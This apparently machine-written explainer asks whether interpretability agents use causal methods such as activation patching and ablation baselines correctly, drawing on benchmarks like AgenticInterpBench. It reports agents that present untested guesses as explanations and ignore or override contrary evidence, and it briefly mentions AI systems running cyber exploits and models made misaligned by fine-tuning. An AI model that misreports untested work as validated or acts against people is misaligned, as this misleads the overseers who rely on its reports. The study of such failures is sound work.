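# Do automated interpretability agents apply causal methods correctly?

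## Circuits, interventions and the agents that study them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. For most of its history, researchers did this work manually. They guessed what some part of a model did, changed that part, observed the effect on the output and revised the guess. Since about 2023, research groups have given more and more of this work to language models. An *interpretability agent* is a language-model system that chooses, runs and interprets experiments on another model's internals, then writes up how that model works. The write-up's reliability depends largely on whether the agent handled the experiments correctly.

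### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector, called the *residual stream*, for each token position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in, so later layers can use what earlier layers added.

Attention heads and MLP layers do most of the writing to the residual stream. An *attention head* moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each position up to the current one and copies over some of what the stream holds there. These weights are called its attention pattern. An *MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer* transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a test model, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Researchers name heads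 by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 8.6 is in the ninth layer.

After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*. The difference between two logits fixes how much likelier one token is than the other:

$$\frac{p(\text{Mary})}{p(\text{John})} = e^{\,\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})}$$

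A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 3 means about 20 to 1.

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour of a model. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1.

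The circuit that Wang and colleagues published contains 26 attention heads. Together they find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John", attend back to the first and write a signal that the name has occurred before. *S-inhibition heads* act at the final "to", where they use that signal to make the name mover heads attend less to "John". *Name mover heads* then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Induction heads, working with previous token heads, detect the repetition by a second route. Negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, and the researchers could only guess why. Backup name movers do little until someone removes the regular name movers, and then take over the copying.

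When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. The account is partial because it covers only attention heads. Removing all the MLP layers after the first leaves the model unable to do the task, and the researchers had not worked out what those layers contribute.

### One activation patch

An attention pattern can show that a head attends to a name, but not that the model's answer depends on the head. To show that, a researcher needs an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the model's internal values. The most common is *activation patching*, which replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. The example below uses head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, at the final word "to". Its logit differences are invented round numbers, always the logit for "Mary" minus the logit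 for "John".

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The logit difference is 4.0, strongly in favour of "Mary".
2. **Counterfactual run.** The model reads the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", so the right answer is now "John". The difference is −4.0. The researcher saves what head 8.6 wrote at "to".
3. **Patched run.** The model reads the clean sentence again. When the computation reaches head 8.6 at "to", the researcher overwrites the head's output with the saved one and lets every later component recompute. The difference comes out at 2.0.

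The patch moved the answer by 2.0 out of the 8.0 that separate the clean run from the counterfactual run, or a quarter of the way. The patch directly changed only the head's output, so that change caused the shift. The shift includes the responses of later components, which makes it a *total effect*. Its size also depends on the counterfactual, and choosing a poor one is a common mistake. Wang and colleagues mostly used sentences with three unrelated names, which removes different information than swapping one name does.

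Researchers also patch in the other direction. The textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes putting the clean value into the corrupted run to see whether the right answer comes back. This is closer to testing whether the component's value is enough to restore the behaviour, whereas the patch above tests how far the behaviour depends on it. If a report states only "we patched head 8.6", the reader can't tell which was measured. Either way, a full sweep takes one run per component. This takes little compute for GPT-2 small, which has 156 heads and MLP layers in total, but larger models need more, and researchers often substitute faster estimates.

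### Finding components and explaining them

The patch suggests that head 8.6 belongs in the circuit, but it doesn't show whether the head writes the name "John", the position of the first "John", or both. Wang and colleagues needed a further set of counterfactual sentences to establish that S-inhibition heads write both, and that position matters more. Finding which components belong to a circuit is called *localization*, and describing what each one does is called *explanation*. An agent can succeed at one and fail at the other, and the studies of agents usually test only one.

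Researchers automated localization first. In their course notes, *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) divide the manual workflow into three steps: choosing a task, a dataset and a metric; deciding which components are candidates; and patching away whatever the behaviour does not need. Automated Circuit DisCovery (ACDC; Conmy et al., 2023) automates the last step. It patches the connections between components one at a time and deletes a connection if patching it changes the metric by less than a preset threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit.

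ACDC scored only 0.596 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement with known circuits, while an older method, subnetwork probing, scored 0.692. ACDC did better on a control in which the researchers scrambled a network's attention weights so that the network could no longer do the task. Subnetwork probing still found circuits that seemed to perform the task, and ACDC did not. Atkinson and Prakash see the lasting contribution as the idea that researchers could automate circuit discovery and check the result against known circuits.

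People choose the prompts, metric and threshold for ACDC, which then runs a fixed search and outputs a list of connections, with no claim about what they do. An agent makes many of these choices itself and states its conclusions in English. This lets it study things that no fixed search covers, but it can also make mistakes that ACDC cannot, such as choosing a poor prompt, misreading a number or drawing a conclusion that does not follow.

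### How an agent works

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a typical agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. The agent only explains circuits that people have already found. It receives 20 prompts for a task and the circuit's components, which it investigates one at a time.

In each round, the agent reads the results of the previous experiments, writes three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and proposes the next experiments with a reason for each. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the output. When the agent is satisfied, it stops and reports a short description of the component and its main evidence. On average, it made 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each component. Finally, Claude groups components that seem to do the same job, without any new experiments.

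The agent has four tools:

- the *logit lens*, which converts the model's intermediate state into next-token probabilities, as though the model had stopped computing there;
- attention patterns, which show where a head looks;
- a token counter, which tells the agent which position to target;
- activation patching, for which the agent writes its own pairs of prompts.

Patching is the only one of these methods that intervenes on the model. An agent that used only the others, which are observational, could still produce a fluent and plausible description of an attention head.

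Some of the experiments are sensible. To test whether a head in the indirect-object circuit responds only to acts of giving, the agent wrote "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". To test whether the sentence has to involve people, it tried one about a company and its client. However, Claude Opus 4.1 could recite much of this circuit from memory, so a correct answer on this task is weak evidence of good experimental work.

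### From test functions to general coding agents

The first systems of this kind studied functions from the outside, without examining the internals of a language model. In *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark of functions with known structure and let "automated interpretability agents" probe them. An agent would feed a function inputs such as "Japan", "Mexico" and "Peru", look at the outputs and describe the rule. The researchers concluded that methods based only on the language models of the day were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretability tasks robustly.

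In 2024 Rott Shaham and colleagues followed with MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, which used a version of GPT-4 that could read images to study vision models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor, SAIA, that can run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA writes code freely and can reuse the results of earlier experiments, whereas MAIA had to fit each experiment into one prescribed function. SAIA's tools generate images, edit them to make controlled counterfactuals and retrieve the images that activate a given unit most strongly. All of these tools vary the network's input, but patching changes values inside the network.

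By 2025 special-purpose systems were no longer necessary. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that general models such as Claude and Gemini already did interpretability research when told to, and that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. Tan thinks the field suits research agents unusually well, because the experiments run entirely on a computer and the findings can be tested causally. This is true, but it doesn't mean that anyone has tested a given finding.

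### What people want the agents for

The demand comes mostly from safety work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) gave two relevant reasons why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved towards research with near-term uses. The first is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. The second is that AI systems have misbehaved in ways that call for forensic investigation, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. Such investigations often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

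Lindsey was arguing for interpretability in general, and people could in principle do all of it. But Haklay and colleagues describe human expertise as the bottleneck in this work, and other groups are counting on agents. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind list making investigations systematic enough for agents to do as one of the field's successes.

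The most ambitious plan also has the agent repair the model. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez imagines a doctor who doubts a medical model's diagnosis and says why. An agent would turn the objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals, find the components responsible, choose an edit, apply it permanently and report what changed. This is a research agenda, and no such system exists yet. If the agent picked the wrong components, it would edit the wrong part of the model, and the doctor would have no independent way of noticing. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety.

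### Three sources of a misleading circuit

A *misleading circuit* is a claimed circuit and an account of what it does that together would give a careful reader a false belief about how the model produces its behaviour. It can arise in three ways.

**Agent error** is a mistake that a competent researcher with the same tools would have avoided. For example, the agent might patch the wrong token position or read a fall in the logit difference as a rise.

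**Method limit** means that the experiment was done properly but would have misled a person too. Textbook language can hide this, as when *Agentic Large Language Models* presents activation patching as a way to "make definitive causal claims". *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) is more cautious and calculates how much patching one site at a time can miss. It considers an idealized family of possible mechanisms with simple linear-plus-constant connections between the sites. Such patches cannot detect 30% of the family's dimensions (roughly, the independent ways in which its members can differ) when there are two sites, and 71.4% when there are five.

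In an **overstated report**, the experiment and its interpretation are sound, but the written conclusion claims more than they support.

The same experiment can go wrong in any of these ways. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. Suppose an agent runs that test and concludes that the name movers hardly matter. The small drop reflects a limit of the method, and it surprised the human researchers too, who then looked for heads that had compensated. An agent that could have run the same follow-up but didn't has made an error. If it then writes that name movers "play no role in the task", the report is also overstated, because its only evidence is a 5% drop after removing them. The remedies differ because a more capable agent may run the follow-up unprompted, but it won't make the first number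 more informative.

The evidence on how often each of these happens comes from separate studies of separate steps. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent the right components and scored its explanations, so their results don't show whether it could have found those components itself. The tests of ACDC scored localization and involved no written explanations. Other studies use other agents, models and tasks, so one can't simply multiply the error rates to estimate how often an agent's circuit misleads overall.

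## Whether the agent runs an experiment that tests its hypothesis

An agent can write a plausible description without testing anything, so readers of its report first need to know whether it ran a causal test and whether that test concerned the claim in the report.

### What counts as a test

A *causal test* of a hypothesis is an intervention with at least one possible result that would support the hypothesis and one that would count against it. Changing something inside the model isn't enough, because an experiment can't separate the hypothesis from its most plausible rival if both lead to the same expected result. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) traces this requirement to Karl Popper and frames it as asking of any result, even a welcome one, what the evidence would look like if the hypothesis were wrong. People don't ask this spontaneously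 either, and scientists learn the habit over years of training.

An agent might study a tiny transformer that reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a", the transformer outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. The agent might suspect that the first MLP layer marks each letter as "x" or "not x", and that a later attention head averages the marks.

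*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that recorded what the MLP layer writes for different letters. The layer's output for "x" was about 2.65 away from its outputs for other letters, which were 0.04 to 0.07 apart from each other. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit a model in which the layer marks "x" and no later component reads the mark.

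To test the hypothesis, the agent can run the model on "c, x, a" and overwrite the layer's output at the second position with its output for a letter other than "x". If the hypothesis is right, the model should output 0, 0, 0, as if it had seen no "x". If the model gets its information about "x" from somewhere else, the output should stay at 0, 1/2, 1/3. The opposite patch, which writes the "x" output at the third position, should give 0, 1/2, 2/3. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, patched in both directions and measured normalized effects of about 0.97 and 0.99, close to the full predicted change.

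Activation norms (the lengths of the vectors that components write) are observations, like attention patterns and logit-lens readings. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) present an agent system with a library of 32 interpretability methods, and their guide to the library separates such observations from causal evidence. They treat rankings by size as correlational there, because a large value doesn't establish that the behaviour needs the component. They also warn that a property can be readable from a model's activations without being causally important.

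### Circuits with a known answer

To score an agent's explanation, researchers need a circuit whose workings they know but the agent can't recite from memory. Khan and colleagues therefore used *planted circuits*, which researchers build into a model.

The construction starts with *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions match what a transformer can do. An instruction that changes the value at each position separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that selects positions and averages over them becomes an attention head. Anyone who has the program therefore knows what each component does. The fraction-of-"x" program has one step of each kind, and its compiled model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the "is it x?" mark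 and one for the running fraction.

Compiled models look very little like trained ones, since most of their weights are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to follow the same programs. Their method uses activation patching during training. Write $\text{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ for the output of model $M$ on a base input $b$ when component $V$ takes the value it would have on a source input $s$. The first part of the training loss is

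$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{IntInv}(M^H, b, s, V^H),\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V^H))\big)$$

Here $M^H$ is the compiled model, $M^L$ is the new transformer, and $\Pi(V^H)$ is the part of the new transformer that should correspond to $V^H$. The loss is small when patching $V^H$ in the compiled model has the same effect on the output as patching $\Pi(V^H)$ in the new transformer.

That leaves a loophole, because parts of the new transformer with no counterpart in the program could still do some of the work. A second term closes it:

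$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{IntInv}(M^L, b, s, V^L)\big)$$

Here $V^L$ is a part outside the circuit and $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$, so the training penalizes any change caused by patching $V^L$. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until both conditions held on every validation input.

The right answer for these models is therefore a fact about how they respond to interventions. An agent that patches a component is checking the same property that the training enforced, so the benchmark is well suited to causal tests. However, when Gupta and colleagues replaced components' outputs with zeros, parts outside the planted circuits also affected the result. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that researchers widely regard this kind of ablation as unreliable.

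Khan and colleagues took 84 of these models and annotated all 163 circuit components, 120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads, to make a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. They left out the indirect-object models, whose circuit is too well known. Each component has a one-sentence description and one of five tags:

- *mapper* (72 components): transforms the value at each position separately;
- *combiner* (33): merges two or more earlier signals into one;
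- *indicator* (15): detects a property of a single input and emits a yes-or-no signal;
- *aggregator* (32): summarizes several positions, for example as a count or a fraction;
- *router* (11): copies content from one position to another.

The first three are always MLP layers and the last two are always attention heads.

### The HyVE loop and its scores

Khan and colleagues call their agent HyVE, for Hypothesize, Validate, Explain. It receives the circuit's components and a few example inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It then works through the components one at a time.

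1. **Observe.** HyVE writes a plan for what to measure, writes Python code for it, runs the code and summarizes the result. Its instructions forbid interventions at this stage.
2. **Hypothesize.** It proposes what the component computes, at which positions, and what later components gain from it. It doesn't see the five tags yet.
3. **Validate.** It plans an experiment, states the result it expects if the hypothesis is correct, and writes and runs the code. The experiment must include at least one intervention. HyVE then decides between "support" and "refute", and its instructions favour "refute" when the result is ambiguous.

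HyVE sends a refuted hypothesis back to the second step, along with the reason it failed. It is allowed three hypotheses per component and five attempts at running code per stage. If no hypothesis survives, it keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation. At the end, it assigns the tags, writes the descriptions and infers what task the whole circuit performs.

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen-3-Coder-30B. The first four rows below cover the whole benchmark, and the last two come from human ratings of 17 components.

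| | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code calls that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Hypothesis grounding (0 to 2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Validation plan (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because the agent can see from a component's name whether it is an MLP layer or a head. A rule that answered "mapper" for every MLP layer and "aggregator" for every head would get 104 of the 163 tags right, or 64%. Qwen scored 67%, only 3 points higher, and Claude scored 79%, 15 points higher.

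Description quality is more informative. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each graded every description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower of the two grades counted. Their grades agreed well with human raters' grades. The best models scored just under 0.6, so many of their descriptions were wrong or only partly right.

### Plans that leave out part of the claim

*Hypothesis grounding* measures whether a hypothesis follows from what the agent observed. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each wrote fully grounded hypotheses for 16 of the 17 components, and Qwen did so for 7. Qwen often began with a valid but generic observation and then added unsupported details, such as roles for particular neurons. Only one of the paper's authors rated the hypotheses, and a grounded hypothesis can still be false, but the three stronger models were evidently basing theirs on what they observed.

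The agents did worse at planning experiments. A plan earned 2 points if it directly tested the hypothesis, 1 if it was relevant but indirect or incomplete, and 0 if it didn't test the hypothesis. The raters ignored whether the hypothesis was true and whether the code later worked. Claude averaged 1.24, so its typical plan tested the hypothesis only indirectly or in part.

In one of the benchmark's tasks, the model labels each word as spam or not. For "Hi, offer, free" it outputs "not spam, spam, spam". The circuit's first MLP layer checks each word against a list of spam keywords. HyVE observed that this layer had high, stable activation norms and that a few neurons dominated its output. From this it hypothesized that the layer detects spam patterns by combining features from earlier words. It planned to patch the layer's output at the spam words and replace neuron 31's activity with its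 average, and it expected the model's performance to drop.

The hypothesis contains two claims: that the layer matters for detecting spam, and that it combines information from earlier words. The plan tests only the first. A drop in performance is what one would expect from a layer that combines earlier words, and equally from one that checks each word separately, which is what this layer does. A better experiment would keep the word the same and change what comes before it:

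| Experiment | If the layer checks each word separately | If the layer combines earlier words |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the layer's output at spam words | Performance drops | Performance drops |
| At "offer" in "Hi, offer", insert the layer's output at "offer" in "free, offer" | Label stays the same | Label may change |

HyVE's decision rule makes this kind of gap worse because "support" applies to the whole hypothesis. If performance dropped as expected, the untested claim about earlier words would be accepted along with the tested one. A reader of the final description could then easily take a real intervention as evidence for both claims.

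The same problem came up in the fraction-of-"x" model. For the attention head that computes the running fraction, one HyVE plan was to replace the head's output with its average and see how the model's output changed. This tests whether the model needs the head, but not whether the head attends equally to all earlier positions or mainly to those containing "x". The head attends to all earlier positions equally, but in one description HyVE claimed that it attends mainly to those containing "x". An agent could have caught the mistake by forcing the head's attention to be uniform. If the head already attends uniformly, the output should barely change.

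Some plans did not test the hypothesis at all. One task was to multiply each number in a list by the list's length, and the hypothesis was that an MLP layer applies a nonlinear transformation to each token. The plan was to remove the layer's three most active neurons and check whether another neuron had a causal effect, which would not show whether the transformation is nonlinear.

The plan ratings are less reliable than the other scores. Two graduate students rated each plan, and the lower rating counted, but the students often disagreed. Their agreement on these components was 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.83 for descriptions. Gemini's lead over Claude is only three points, 24 to 21 out of a possible 34, with just 17 components rated per model. GPT-5.4's lead is more reliable. When two language models graded the plans for the whole benchmark, GPT-5.4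 averaged 1.85 and no other model exceeded 1.13. The graders were GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but the lower grade counted, which limits how much either could favour its own plans.

### Good plans lost to failing code

GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but its code was the least reliable, and nearly half of its attempts to run Python ended in an error. Claude wrote the weakest plans and the most reliable code, which ran 93% of the time. Gemini was in between on both, and it wrote the best task descriptions and, by a small margin, the best component descriptions.

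Most of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes. The agents got array shapes wrong, misused functions in the interpretability library, or did not store their output under the name that HyVE required. They also miscounted positions, because each input begins with an extra marker token that shifts the other tokens by one position.

After five failed attempts, HyVE has to reach a verdict with the evidence it has. As a result, GPT-5.4 left more components without a supported hypothesis than Claude or Gemini did. For those components, the final answer was the last tentative guess, which the benchmark scored the same way as a tested hypothesis. Someone who saw only the finished descriptions couldn't tell which hypotheses had been tested. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to people who review the agent's work.

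These are plainly the agent's errors, and they are probably the easiest to fix. Khan and colleagues suggest stricter helper functions and better support for running code. Running more attempts would also be affordable, since the most expensive model, Claude, cost about $1.76 per circuit and Gemini cost $0.40. But the success rate measures only whether the code ran without crashing. Code with an off-by-one mistake can patch the wrong token and still return a number, so Claude's 93% is an upper limit on how often its code did what the plan described.

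### What agents do when nobody requires a test

HyVE's instructions require an intervention, so its results can't show whether an agent would choose to run one. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, running on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It received the same context as HyVE but not the prescribed workflow.

Claude Code performed a causal intervention in 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied only on observations, and in the other 4 it worked out an answer from the examples and never loaded the model. Yet it identified the task as often as HyVE did, 77% of the time. HyVE produced better tags and component descriptions, and 94% of its code calls ran, against 69% for Claude Code.

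The tie is understandable, because a capable model told that "c, x, a" produces 0, 1/2, 1/3 can guess the task without examining the network's internals. When HyVE writes the task description, it is instructed to trust the examples over the mechanism if the two conflict. A correct task description is therefore almost no evidence that an agent understood the circuit. In their review, Barez and colleagues note that interpretability agents can work from behaviour alone, and that current internal tools, such as activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations), have not clearly improved the agents' results.

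Component descriptions should depend more on experiments. Khan and colleagues tested this by removing HyVE's validation step, so each first hypothesis went straight into the final answer.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description quality, with validation | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Description quality, without | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Correct task descriptions, with validation | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
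| Correct task descriptions, without | 60% | 65% | 69% | 24% |

Validation helped Claude and Gemini noticeably. It did little for GPT-5.4, whose tests often failed to run, or for Qwen, whose plans were poor. GPT-5.4's three-point gain in task accuracy is smaller than the variation between its repeated runs on a subset of the tasks. Removing the observation step instead of validation lowered Claude's task accuracy even more, from 75% to 57%. Each model kept most of its score without a causal test. Haklay and colleagues saw something similar with Claude Opus 4.1. Their agent, which ran its own experiments, matched published explanations about as well as a single call to the model that only read a fixed batch of results.

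Tests matter even when the guesses are this good, because not every guess can be checked against a known answer. Claude's untested descriptions averaged 0.51 out of 1, and on a circuit with no answer key nobody knows which of them are wrong. An experiment that could have refuted a description is one of the few things that would help a reader tell which descriptions are right. Khan and colleagues treat the run without validation purely as a diagnostic, and hold that even a correct description needs a causal test before anyone accepts it as a mechanistic explanation.

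### Whether the conclusion depended on the test

An agent that runs a test may not use the result. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proves a simple version of this. For any record of an agent's work that ends in a correct answer, one can construct two agents that would produce exactly that record, one that would change its answer if the data changed and one that wouldn't. A grader who sees only that record can't tell which agent produced it. The same problem applies to the 15 cases in which Claude Code did intervene. The transcripts show that it ran an experiment, but not whether a different result would have led to a different description.

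To find out whether an agent's answer depends on the evidence, one has to change the evidence and run the agent again. Zhang and Li did this with 18 questions about single-cell biology, using Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. For each question, they removed the relevant evidence from one version of the data and reversed it in another. The Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy on the original data and 83% with no data. Only 41% of their runs met all three criteria: the agent gave the correct answer, reacted when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene that was the correct answer, and the agent chose it even though it had noticed the gene was missing.

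Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of the reason agents sometimes don't follow reversed evidence. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in the ten questions about genes, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but they were less likely to follow it when they recognized the gene.

Researchers could run the same kind of check on planted circuits by training two models that behave identically but have two heads' roles swapped. InterpBench's training method allows this because it assigns the program's heads to randomly chosen heads in the same layer. An agent that relies on its experiments should also swap its descriptions of the two heads, while an agent that reasons from the examples would have no basis for doing so.

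Agents in other sciences also often fail to act on what they find. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) analysed language-model agents on problems that require testing hypotheses. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs, and revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26%. HyVE forces a revision by showing the model the refuted hypothesis again and asking for a new one. This may be one reason HyVE's structured loop beat Claude Code on component descriptions, even though both used the same model.

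### Larger circuits and newer models

AgenticInterpBench tests a narrow part of an interpretability agent's work. Its circuits have about two components on average and carry out small algorithms such as counting and sorting, while a circuit in a naturally trained model can have dozens of heads. The benchmark also identifies the important components for the agent, so it doesn't test localization. All the HyVE results come from one set of prompts and one library of helper functions. In a case study on a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, Claude described eight components correctly and Gemini only one, so the ranking on planted circuits may not hold for naturally trained models.

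The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and studies of newer models haven't again counted how often an agent chooses to intervene. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave the agents only a tool for measuring activations and ran the causal tests themselves after the agents had submitted their answers.

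The Mechanist study comes closer. Wang, Fang and colleagues took the main claims of 16 interpretability papers and had three systems test them without access to the papers. One was Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8. Three human experts scored the experiments, partly on whether the system had backed causal claims with genuine interventions. Mechanist scored 83.3% for experiment design, and Claude Code scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower than Mechanist across the four graded dimensions. In one steering experiment, Claude Code used a fixed strength that it hadn't chosen systematically, while Mechanist calibrated the strength on separate data. The design score also covers controls, metrics and the choice of method, so it doesn't show how often Claude Code skipped the intervention. But it suggests that a newer model, free to choose its method, often went beyond observation.

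Mechanist's own research includes a test that could clearly have failed. Running on Claude Opus 4.7, it studied how Pythia-1B, a small open model, keeps track of what other people believe. It hypothesized that one attention head handles questions like "Where does James think the final is?" when James is mistaken. Removing the head cut accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34%. Accuracy on questions about the true location was still 71%, and the model's general ability to predict text barely changed. Both would have fallen as well if the head were important for everything. Removing random heads had little effect. Mechanist removed the head by setting its output to zero, the same kind of ablation that gave misleading results on the planted circuits.

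## Choosing the baseline for an ablation or a patch

Mechanist replaced its attention head's output with zero, but another value might have given a different result. A transformer can't run without some value in that position, so the experimenter has to choose one. The value that replaces a component's output is called the *baseline*.

### Five baselines for the same head

Suppose a head outputs a single number, 3 + 2*s*. The signal *s* is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, and nothing else in the output depends on the prompt. Suppose also that the model's logit difference equals the head's output, so it is 5 when *s* = +1 and 1 when *s* = −1. On a prompt with *s* = +1, the usual baselines give these results:

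| Baseline | Value put in | Fall in logit difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 | What if the head writes nothing at all? |
| Mean | The head's average output over a set of prompts: 3 | 2 | How much does it matter that the output differs from its average here? |
| Resample | The output on a randomly drawn prompt: 5 or 1 | 0 or 4 (average 2) | What if the head responds to some other prompt? |
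| Counterfactual | The output on a chosen prompt with *s* = −1: 1 | 4 | What if the head carries the opposite signal? |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on average: 3 | 2 | How well can the model do with no information from the head? |

The optimal constant depends on how one measures damage. Here, 3 gives the smallest average squared error in the logit difference.

The constant 3 is in the head's output on every prompt, so it can't help distinguish one prompt from another. Zero ablation removes both this constant and the signal, so 3 of the 5 units it measures have nothing to do with the task. A head that always output 3 would score 3 under zero ablation and 0 under every other baseline in the table. The counterfactual patch scores twice as much as mean ablation because it replaces the right signal with the wrong one, while mean ablation only removes the right one.

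Zero ablation still has its uses. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge during training for reasoning, splits a head's output in the same way, into an average and the variation around it. It uses zero ablation to measure how benchmark scores change when heads are removed completely, and it treats a large drop as evidence only about complete removal.

The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts go into the mean. If every prompt in the set has *s* = +1, the mean is 5, and the ablation changes nothing on the example prompt. Even with the right mean, an experimenter can miss the effect by averaging the change in logit difference over both kinds of prompt. The ablation lowers the logit difference by 2 when *s* = +1 and raises it by 2 when *s* = −1, so the average change is zero.

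For a fine-tuned model, the baseline can also come from the model before fine-tuning. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on risky financial advice. They replaced the outputs of five heads with the original model's outputs for the same text, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5%. This baseline tests what fine-tuning changed in those heads while preserving what they did before.

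In real circuits, too, whether a model needs a component is a separate question from what the component carries. Khan and colleagues worked out by hand what ten components do when Llama-3-8B answers sums of the form A + B + C. Zeroing head 16.21 at the final token cut accuracy from 100% to 19%, which shows that the model needs the head but not why. They then replaced the head's output with its output from a sum with a different first number. The model gave that other sum's answer 98% of the time, so the head evidently carries the first number.

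Removing the MLP in layer 29 did not reduce accuracy, but counterfactual patches to it still moved the logits towards the wrong answer by about 1.3. Its output therefore affects later computation, even though the model can do the task without it.

### Values the model doesn't normally produce

The head in the example outputs either 5 or 1. Later layers have never received a 0 from it, so we may learn little about how the model normally works from their response to a 0. The mean, 3, has the same problem because the head never outputs it either, though it at least lies between the two values the head does output.

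Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation can do damage. *Deletion* removes information that the model was using. *Spoofing* adds misleading information. The model may then treat the prompt as a different one, or enter an incoherent state that never arose in training. People who ask how much a component matters usually want to know the effect of deletion.

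Their remedy is to search for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(x,a),\ M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction on prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ outputs $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. Zero, mean and resample ablation also insert values that carry no information about the current prompt. None of them can do less damage than the optimal constant $a^*$. Zero and mean ablation each insert a constant, and resampling's expected loss is an average over the constants it might insert, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. All four methods delete the same information, so any damage beyond the optimum comes from spoofing. With squared error, the damage in the worked example is 4 for the optimal constant and the mean, 8 for resampling and 13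 for zero.

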